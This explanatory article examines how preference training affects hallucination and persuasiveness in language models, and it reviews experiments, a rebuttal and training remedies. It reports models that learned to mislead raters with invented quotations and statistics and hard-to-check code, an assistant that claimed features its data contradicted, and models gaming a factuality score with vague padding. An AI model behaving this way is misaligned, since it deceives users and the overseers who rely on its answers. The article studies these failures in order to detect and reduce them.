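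The people who write the example answers rely on their own knowledge and can't see what the model has already learned. An example that expands PGGB correctly teaches a model that has learned the expansion to give it, but can teach any other model to make up expansions, just as a rater's correction can. Writing "I don't know" instead would teach the first model to withhold an answer it could have given correctly.

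Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it scores the model's own answers. With a penalty for wrong answers, the model can learn when to decline, and nobody has to find out in advance which questions it can answer correctly. But this works only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes knowledge from guesswork. The calibration of the pretrained GPT-4 is evidence that such a signal exists, at least for multiple-choice questions.

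The first half of the argument, about imitation, has mixed support. Chen and colleagues cite findings that training on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination, as Schulman predicted. Li and colleagues' results fit too, since supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss, but their models may just have become worse at multiple-choice tests. In InstructGPT's results, however, supervised fine-tuning reduced false answers on TruthfulQA with both prompts, and it cut made-up information on tasks with a supplied text from 41% to 8%. The tasks with a supplied text aren't a fair test of the argument, because the model doesn't need to know facts that are in the text. TruthfulQA isn't ideal either, since its questions are mostly about myths, not facts the model has never come across.

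The second half, about reinforcement learning, depends on the reward. Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for admitting uncertainty, and it learned to abstain. In *KARL*, a reward only for right answers eliminated abstentions. A reward model trained on comparisons could encourage or discourage abstention, depending on how raters treat "I don't know". InstructGPT abstained much less than the supervised model when told to be cautious, even though its raters had instructions to reward humility. Schulman himself considered ordinary comparisons too weak a signal and suggested penalizing a model more heavily for making things up.

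Models can also learn to abstain without reinforcement learning. CASAL trains a model by adjusting its internal activity. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* reports that, with 640 examples, the method reduced wrong attempts at questions whose answers the model didn't know at least as much as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO did with 12,800. Schulman's argument is strongest as a claim that reinforcement learning can teach abstention with a suitable reward, but it doesn't show that RLHF on ordinary preferences will do so.

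### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Current models do much better on hard factual questions than models did a year ago. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a net score of 67, with 79% of its answers right. Artificial Analysis had by then made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

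Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. But its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's definition would be near 57%, because that definition divides the 12% by only the 21% of questions the model didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. They nearly always abstained or gave a partial answer when they couldn't give a correct one. LFM3-1.7B was next, at 8%. This tiny model probably knows few of the answers, so its rate is presumably low because it often declined to answer.

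A new version of a model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5 (72.6% compared with 63.6%) but also higher accuracy (67.2% compared with 65.4%). Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions and Fable 5 to about 22%, so the extra wrong answers offset the extra right ones and the net scores were level. Similarly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure.

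These rates come from difficult questions chosen to expose gaps in knowledge, so they don't predict how often a chatbot will mislead someone who asks for a recipe or a summary of a contract. They also don't isolate the effect of preference training. A model may score higher because it is larger, had better pretraining data, or was rewarded for abstaining. The setting that controls how long a model reasons also affects its score. With the same training, Fable 5.2 had net scores of 67, 65 and 64 at its three highest settings.

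Training for reasoning may raise the hallucination rate. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared ordinary models with counterparts trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The reasoning models hallucinated far more on all three tests, including TruthfulQA, whether they had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning or by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Those models date from early 2025, and the results of late 2026 show that a model can combine strong reasoning with a low hallucination rate. But if reasoning training adds more errors than preference training removes, a new model could still hallucinate more than its predecessor. Separating the two effects would require testing copies saved between the training stages, and for most leading models only the developer has those.

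## Checking whether the model has become more convincing instead of more accurate

Two versions of a model can give equally many false answers and still differ in how often people notice them. If preference training makes false answers more persuasive, users will believe more of them, and raters will miss more of them in the next round of comparisons. Grading against an answer key doesn't detect this change, so the developer also has to show the answers to people who don't have the key and check how often they notice the false ones.

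### The false approval test

The setup is the same as for measuring the hallucination rate before and after preference training, except that raters also judge every answer right or wrong. Each rater sees a question at most once and has about as much time and as many sources as the raters who supplied the comparisons. The developer compares the copies on accuracy, approval (the share of all answers that raters judge right) and false approval rate (the share of wrong answers that raters judge right).

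In this made-up example, a model gives 100 answers before training and 100 after each of two alternative training runs.

| | Accuracy | Approval | False approval rate | Share of answers raters misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| After run A | 50% | 75% | 66% | 41% |
| After run B | 65% | 68% | 40% | 25% |

A developer who looked only at approval would choose run A, even though it made the model no more accurate and 13 of the 15 extra answers that raters approved were wrong. Run B corrected 15 answers and left the remaining errors as easy to spot as before.

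The false approval rate can also rise for a harmless reason. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones, and raters approve 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. The overall rate is 40%. If training corrects all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the rate rises to 70%, although no answer has become more persuasive. The developer should therefore calculate the rate only on questions that both copies got wrong.

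### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks and about 150 hours of human judging. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, along with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Several people had already established the right answer without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as right if it passed all the tests for the problem (34 on average).

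The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues put both through supervised fine-tuning and then trained them with PPO. They used three sources of reward, only one of which consisted of comparisons:

- For reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of single answers and their arguments.
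- For programming, the reward was simply whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The programming reward used two tests to imitate hurried reviewers. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different raters' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

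For the main study, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They also recruited 10 students who knew Python. They had first trained a larger group and removed people who were careless or who simply agreed with the model. Raters had 3 minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

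| Task and reward | Change in approval | Answers misjudged, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up misjudging more than half of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

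The false approval rates cover questions that both copies got wrong, about 100 in each setting. Error rates increased for at least 71% of the raters in every setting, so the rise doesn't come from a few gullible people. Nor did the raters make less effort, since they used the full three minutes for both copies' reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The programming result is the weakest statistically because it had only ten raters.

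### How the wrong answers persuaded

Both copies of the reading model made up evidence. The untrained copy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained copy's looked authoritative. When asked what redirecting money to open-access journals would do, the trained copy supported the wrong option with apparent quotations that included dollar figures. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. In other cases, the trained copy quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even a rater who checked the quotation could be misled.

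The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model might begin by defending answer A and finish by defending B, which exposed the error. After training, it defended the same answer throughout, and faulty steps in its reasoning were harder to spot.

The programs became harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer of the small helper functions that let a reviewer check one job at a time. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The rater approved the worse program because it passed every test the rater had written.

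### A control run rewarded for being right

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that whether reinforcement learning makes models misleading depends on the reward.

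For reading, however, part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted approvals. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing trained the model to explain it well. Raters found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as not approving. The programming result is more encouraging, because raters became more confident and better at matching their confidence to the facts.

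### The 2026 rebuttal

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised the most serious challenge to the reading results in 2026, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment but found two faults in its code.

The reward models scored arguments about a passage without being given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible the arguments sounded. The language model was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, it classified 86–88% as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. They estimate that accuracy in the original run went from about 52% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. In their own reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless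 of the question.

They then fixed the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward by giving both models the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

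According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the information was missing by design, because real raters often can't check a long text either. That is a fair description of many rating jobs, and Wen's own human raters had three minutes for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read. But the paper had presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. A developer who hides the source from both the model and the judge makes it impossible for the model to learn the task, and few would do that on purpose.

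The control run doesn't settle the dispute, because its reward came directly from the answer key rather than from the reward models that had no access to the story.

The human measurements still stand. Raters had the passages and approved 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. But the experiment no longer shows that a properly built RLHF system would have this effect. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors also became more convincing. A model could easily become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. They also tested only one of the three settings. They found that the experiment's code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code, but they doubt that this explains most of the result.

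Even without these faults, the experiment would cover only two tasks and small models that were old by 2026. The raters were also hurried, and the payment scheme for the programming task discouraged them from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues didn't test more or less capable raters.

### A model that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids one of these objections, because the model was given the facts it needed. The experiment tested a shopping assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A customer wanted a certain feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices. The assistant's information about the cheapest product showed that the product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the feature out. The researchers compared the assistant before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

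| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | Said the product had the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Most of the new claims in the lower two rows are hallucinations, since they contradict or go beyond the text the assistant had. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. They concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

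A language model stood in for the customers during training, and an AI judge classified the claims, so this experiment doesn't measure whether the false claims persuaded real people. It does show how far a model can depart from facts it has when its reward depends on immediate satisfaction. Real users' satisfaction can also be a poor guide. *RLHS* (2025) reports a human study in which users' immediate ratings of an RLHF-trained model did not correlate significantly with how well it had actually served them. The two did correlate for a model trained on simulated hindsight, which takes account of how a decision turned out.

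### When optimization increases a behaviour

These experiments show what happened to particular models, whereas Shapira and colleagues derived a general condition for when training a model to maximise a reward makes a given behaviour more common. They studied sycophancy, but the mathematics also applies to false answers.

In words, a behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among the answers that the reward favours. More precisely, take all the answers the reference model might give to a prompt. Let *g* be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't. With *r*, *β* and *Z* as in the RLHF formula given earlier, the ideal result of training is:

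new share − old share = Cov(*g*, exp(*r*/*β*)) / *Z*

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have larger multipliers, exp(*r*/*β*), than answers without it. *Z* is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

Here, as in most work on RLHF, *β* is the size of the KL penalty, but Shapira and colleagues use it for the inverse. They write exp(*βr*), so a larger *β* means stronger optimization. A penalty of 0.25 here is equivalent to a *β* of 4 in their paper.

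Because *g* is only ever 0 or 1, the right-hand side can also be written as:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Here *p* is the behaviour's old share, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average multipliers for answers with and without the behaviour. In the PGGB example where 62% of choices went to the false answer, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.63 / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points. This raises the false answer's share from 30% to 41%, as before.

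The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small for a model that already gives the right answer almost every time, so training makes it only slightly more likely to give the false one. If it gave the false expansion 1% of the time before training, the same reward gap would raise that to 1.6%.

Under weak optimization, a behaviour spreads if answers that show it have a higher average reward. Strong optimization gives more weight to rare answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the effect. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are false at first. False answers always score 1, while true answers usually score 0 but score 4 one time in twenty, when they are especially well explained. Training with a KL penalty coefficient of 2 raises the share of false answers to 35%, but a coefficient of 1, which allows stronger optimization, lowers it to 24%. In other cases, weak optimization lowers the share of false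 answers and strong optimization raises it, so a safe result from a weakly optimized model doesn't guarantee a safe result from a strongly optimized one.

A similar rule applies when a reward model picks the best of several answers. A behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-ranked answers, and the very top of the ranking matters more as the number of answers increases.

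### From biased raters to a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues trace a reward model's preference for agreeing with users' mistakes to mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, it will score agreement above correction on average. If the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as the average log-odds is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

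Counting how often agreement wins isn't enough, because the reward also depends on how lopsided each comparison is. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all the mixed pairs, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that feedback produces more sycophancy when people judge answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users do.

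### The agreement penalty

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − *λA*

*A* is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty *λ* (lambda) equals *β* × log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all models no more sycophantic than the reference model. Suppose a user insists that PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time. With one answer of each type, the penalty is 0.49, which exactly cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at its old rate rather than falling.

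Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty that holds sycophancy steady on average. Both versions need an agreement detector, which could be an AI judge or a small trained model. They also need a way to identify which users are mistaken, since penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Agreement can be implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

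The penalty is so far a theoretical result, since Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with it. But they cite a 2024 study in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers.

### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. To factual questions, they added either a user's mistaken guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The larger reward models did no better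 than the smaller ones.

The researchers then had a different model answer the same prompts and used the reward model to pick its best answer. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. This is what the theory predicts, although the researchers used the same reward model to measure the bias and to choose the answers. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model it was trained from.

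The 30–40% figure is uncertain because the instructions that produced agreement may also have produced a warmer or more assertive style, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. Commercial reward models are also often much larger than those tested. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization.

### From agreement to plausible errors

The covariance condition applies unchanged to hallucination. If *g* marks false answers, training raises the hallucination rate whenever those answers have a higher average multiplier than the rest. If *g* marks only well-argued false answers, the condition also describes the pattern Wen and colleagues reported. Persuasive errors can replace clumsy ones while the total number of errors stays the same.

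The cause of the bias only partly carries over from answers that agree with the user to other false answers. A rater may know that the user is wrong and still prefer the answer that agrees, so giving that rater more time won't help. A rater who prefers a plausible error about PGGB usually doesn't know the truth, and a source or an expert can fix that. Shapira and colleagues deliberately leave out errors that a model makes when the user has expressed no belief, so their 30–40% figure doesn't measure how often a reward favours ordinary false answers.

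The penalty applies least well to hallucination. A detector can often recognize agreement with the user from the prompt and the answer alone, but recognizing a false expansion of the acronym PGGB requires the true one for comparison. A developer who could recognize false answers reliably could reward correctness directly.

### Warning signs

A small test can miss a serious change. With about 100 wrong answers from each copy, as in Wen's study, a developer can reliably detect a rise in the false approval rate only if it is around 20 percentage points or more. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 400 wrong answers from each copy.

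Examining a model's internal activity cannot yet replace human judges. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

| Warning sign | What to check next |
|---|---|
| Approval rises much more than accuracy | The false approval rate on questions both copies got wrong |
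| Raters mark more wrong answers as certainly right | The same answers with expert raters and no time limit |
| Answers contain more quotations and statistics | Whether each one appears in the source and supports the claim |
| Programs pass reviewers' tests but fail more of the full set | Whether the code has become harder to read, and what the reviewers' tests leave out |
| The model favours one option whatever the question | Whether the model and the reward model both received the full source |
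| The model makes the same claim when the fact in its source changes | Pairs of prompts that differ only in that fact |
| The reward model scores false answers above true ones | Fresh answers from the current model, including its rare, very high-scoring ones |

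## Building training signals that favour accurate answers

A developer who finds that raters or a reward model favour false answers has to change the training signal, because training longer or adjusting the KL penalty won't solve the problem. The developer can correct the comparisons before training on them, build new comparisons from fact-checks, or stop using comparisons for factual questions and reward correctness directly. Each option needs a checker that can tell true answers from false ones, and the model will also learn from the checker's mistakes.

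### Correcting the pairs

The smallest change is to keep the comparisons and correct the misleading ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, from January 2026, describes a method for this called F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO). Every answer gets a correctness label, and if a false answer was preferred to a true one, the developer reverses the preference. Pairs with one true and one false answer also get a margin, an extra amount by which the model must learn to prefer the true answer. Pairs with two true or two false answers go through ordinary DPO.

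Take the comparison in which a rater preferred "Perfect Guard Group Buy" to the Production Guild of Great Britain. The labels show a false winner and a true loser, so the Guild becomes the winner. The loss for the swapped pair is:

loss = −log σ(*β* × (*m* − margin))

Here *m* is the increase in the log-odds of the winner over the loser since training began. If *β* is 1 and the margin is 2, F-DPO's loss starts at 2.13, when *m* is 0, compared with 0.69 in ordinary DPO. Its update strength starts at 0.88 instead of 0.50. Once the model gives the Guild answer 95% of the time instead of 70%, *m* is about 2.1. Ordinary DPO's update strength has then fallen to 0.11, while F-DPO's is still 0.48. The main experiments used a margin of 100, so updates on these pairs should hardly weaken.

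The dataset began with about 80,000 public comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. A model also rewrote true answers to include two or three subtle errors, which produced more pairs with a clear factual difference. Of the 45,000 pairs in the final set, 20,000 had a true winner and a false loser, 15,000 had two true answers and 10,000 had two false ones.

GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for factual accuracy. The hallucination rate below is the share of answers that scored under 5 out of 10.

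| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports an improvement over the starting model in every case.

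Both parts of the method usually help. On Qwen2-7B, the hallucination rate was 23.8% with ordinary DPO. Swapping alone reduced it to 17.6%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and the two together to 8.2%. When pairs with two false answers were also removed, the rate fell in two of the five models tested and rose in the other three.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from models learning what it accepts. Its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8), but they also measured things other than truth. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the ordinary DPO model's compliant answer scored 1 for factuality because GPT-4o-mini marked it down on ethical grounds, while the F-DPO model's refusal scored 9.

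TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form is a better check because it can be scored without a judge. Qwen2.5-14B got 50.0% of questions right before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval's general requests, where hallucination rates were already low, F-DPO lowered the rate in four models and raised it slightly in three. The rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% in Qwen3-8B, the model that had improved most in the main test.

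F-DPO in this form probably won't teach a model to say "I don't know" either. Under the labelling instructions, GPT-4o-mini had to fail any answer that was incomplete or missing critical facts, so an answer admitting ignorance about PGGB could get the same label as the group-buy answer. The pair would then count as two false answers, and the rater's preference for the group-buy answer would stand. A developer who wants abstentions should give them their own label and rank them between true and false answers.

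### Ranking answers by checked facts

For factual questions, a developer can also use fact-checks instead of raters' choices to pick the preferred answer in each pair. The two projects usually cited for this, both from 2024, are *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, and FLAME by Lin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues describe the approach as using DPO to train a model to prefer its more factual answers to its less factual ones. FLAME also used separate reward components for factuality and for following instructions.

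Chen and colleagues built a version of this to compare with their own method. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers, split them into claims, checked each claim against web pages and calculated the share that was correct. They then paired the two answers with the largest gap in that share, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%.

Matching the lengths of paired answers matters because scoring them by the percentage of claims that are true favours short answers. If one answer makes three safe claims, all true, and another makes twelve, ten of them true, the short one wins by 100% to 83%, although the long one contains over three times as many facts. After enough pairs like that, the model learns to say less. When the lengths match, the winner is more likely to be the more accurate answer and not just the shorter one.

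The results were modest. On biographies, the share of false claims from Qwen3-8B fell from 76.2% to 66.9%. Because the starting rate was so high, even the best of eight biographies contains many errors, and DPO makes those errors more likely along with the rest of the answer. The comparisons were also offline, so they did not cover errors the model made later in training.

### Rewarding answers with no detected error

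In October 2025, Chen and colleagues published their own method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is the yes-or-no reward described earlier. It checks new answers throughout training, and a long answer receives no reward if it contradicts the retrieved documents even once.

Before training, the researchers selected real user requests that called for facts, searched Google using a reference answer to each, and stored up to ten pages per request. During training, a program finds the eight most relevant passages for each new answer. Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the one in training, then checks the whole answer against these passages at once for conflicts, which is two to four times faster than extracting and checking every claim.

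They compared this reward with the fact-ranked methods and with two graded rewards. VeriScore scores an answer by how many of its claims the documents support, and the other graded reward is an AI judge's score for overall quality. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. For Biography and WildHallucination, it shows the share of false claims in long answers, and for PopQA and GPQA, the share of short answers that were wrong when the model was free to abstain.

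| Training | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| Fact-ranked DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| AI judge of overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
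| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% |

(The paper's results section also gives a starting rate of 61.9%, which is the average of Biography and WildHallucination.)

The binary reward had the lowest error rate on all four tests. The AI judge's reward, the closest of these to ordinary preference feedback, increased false claims in both kinds of long answer. VeriScore did almost as well as the binary reward on WildHallucination, but the model's answers became noticeably less useful because the model had learned to raise its score with true but irrelevant facts and vague statements that nobody would dispute.

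Padding doesn't help with an all-or-nothing reward, since every extra claim is another chance to fail. The trained model wrote shorter biographies, mostly by leaving out incorrect claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

On short questions, the model abstained on 55% of PopQA and 28% of GPQA. Correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18% of all questions on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When it had to answer every question, the model was as accurate as before, so it had not lost knowledge.

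The model's average score on ten tests of general ability also stayed about the same, at 62.2 compared with 61.6 before training. This result is slightly less impressive because the researchers stopped training whenever the score on any of those tests fell by more than 10%.

However, the verifier penalizes only contradictions, so an invented detail that no retrieved page mentions can still earn full reward. The researchers also dropped every request for which they found fewer than three pages, which probably removed many of the obscure subjects that models hallucinate about most.

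### Why the model doesn't always abstain

An abstention gets the same reward as a true answer, so the KL penalty is needed to keep the model from abstaining every time. The formula for the ideal RLHF result multiplies the probabilities of true answers and abstentions by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same and only wrong answers become less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, answers wrongly 4% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. If training eliminates the wrong answers, the model is right 99% of the time and still abstains only 1% of the time. On another question, it is wrong 95% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is never right. Abstaining is then the only response that earns a reward, so its rate rises to 100%.

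This works only if the starting model says "I don't know" at least occasionally, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives. Qwen3 did, but for a model that doesn't, the developer can first add some examples of abstention to its training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that this can help a model abstain when it should, if developers apply it carefully.

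### A smaller gain in a second test

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with the binary reward and got far weaker results. On Qwen3-8B, the share of claims that web evidence supported rose from 60.2% to 62.7%, averaged over five tests, but on biographies it fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%. The five-test average fell slightly in three of the other four models.

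They ran the binary reward as a baseline for their own method, and researchers tend to tune baselines less carefully. The training prompts may also have differed. But nobody has explained the gap, so a developer may not see the 30-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured on biographies.

Luo and colleagues' method uses fact-checks to create better examples for fine-tuning. They checked each step of a model's reasoning by web search and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove whatever depended on unreliable steps, without adding anything new. After fine-tuning on about 5,000 such examples, 70.8% of Qwen3-8B's claims had support. However, its coverage score, which compares the number of supported claims with the number expected for that kind of question, fell from 79.4% to 73.1%.

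### Three-way rewards

Paying the same for an abstention as for a true answer isn't the only option. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on four, with relevant documents supplied. These are the averages:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
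|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| −1 for wrong answers and abstentions alike | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward, which scored abstentions as errors, produced the most right answers and nearly eliminated abstention. The three-way reward produced somewhat fewer right answers but cut wrong answers by well over half. The contrast was sharper without documents, where the two-way reward raised wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%. The three-way reward lowered them to 20.5% and reduced right answers by only about one percentage point.

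Like the partial credit discussed earlier, the reward for abstaining sets a confidence threshold for answering. Here the threshold is 25% for a reward of −0.5, 50% for 0 and 75% for 0.5. Wei and colleagues tried all three on CRAG, the set they trained on:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

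They call 0 the best setting, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same scoring rule. The developer of a medical product might well prefer the setting in the last row.

Wei and colleagues also showed that a poor checker can badly distort training. When they replaced their AI verifier with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on nearly everything. Only 3.6% of its responses were wrong, but almost none were right. This is likely because simple rules reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a model is right 80% of the time and the checker rejects 40% of its right answers, only 48% of its answers pass. The average reward for answering is then −0.04, so the model scores higher by abstaining.

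A fixed reward also treats easy and hard questions alike. *KARL* points out that when training compares sampled answers within a group, the model stops learning from a question once all the answers to it are of the same kind, because their rewards no longer differ. Several methods from 2026 therefore adjust the reward to the model's own performance. *TIAR* (2026) adapts to the difficulty of each question without requiring the developer to set a level of risk. *CalibraRL* (October 2026) uses the right and wrong answers in each group to estimate how reliable the model is on a question, and sets the reward for abstaining according to that estimate.

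### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model answer but makes it state how sure it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues at MIT. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* the confidence the model states, the reward is:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about PGGB. If it claims to be certain, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.6. If it says 20%, it averages 0.04, the highest average possible for that answer. A rule like this is called a proper scoring rule, because a model does best under it by stating its true chance of being right. More generally, a model that states its true chance *p* averages *p*², so it also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

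The common logarithmic scoring rule is also proper, but combining it with a reward for correctness can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The squared penalty avoids this because an honest answer with probability *p* of being right averages *p*², which is never below zero.

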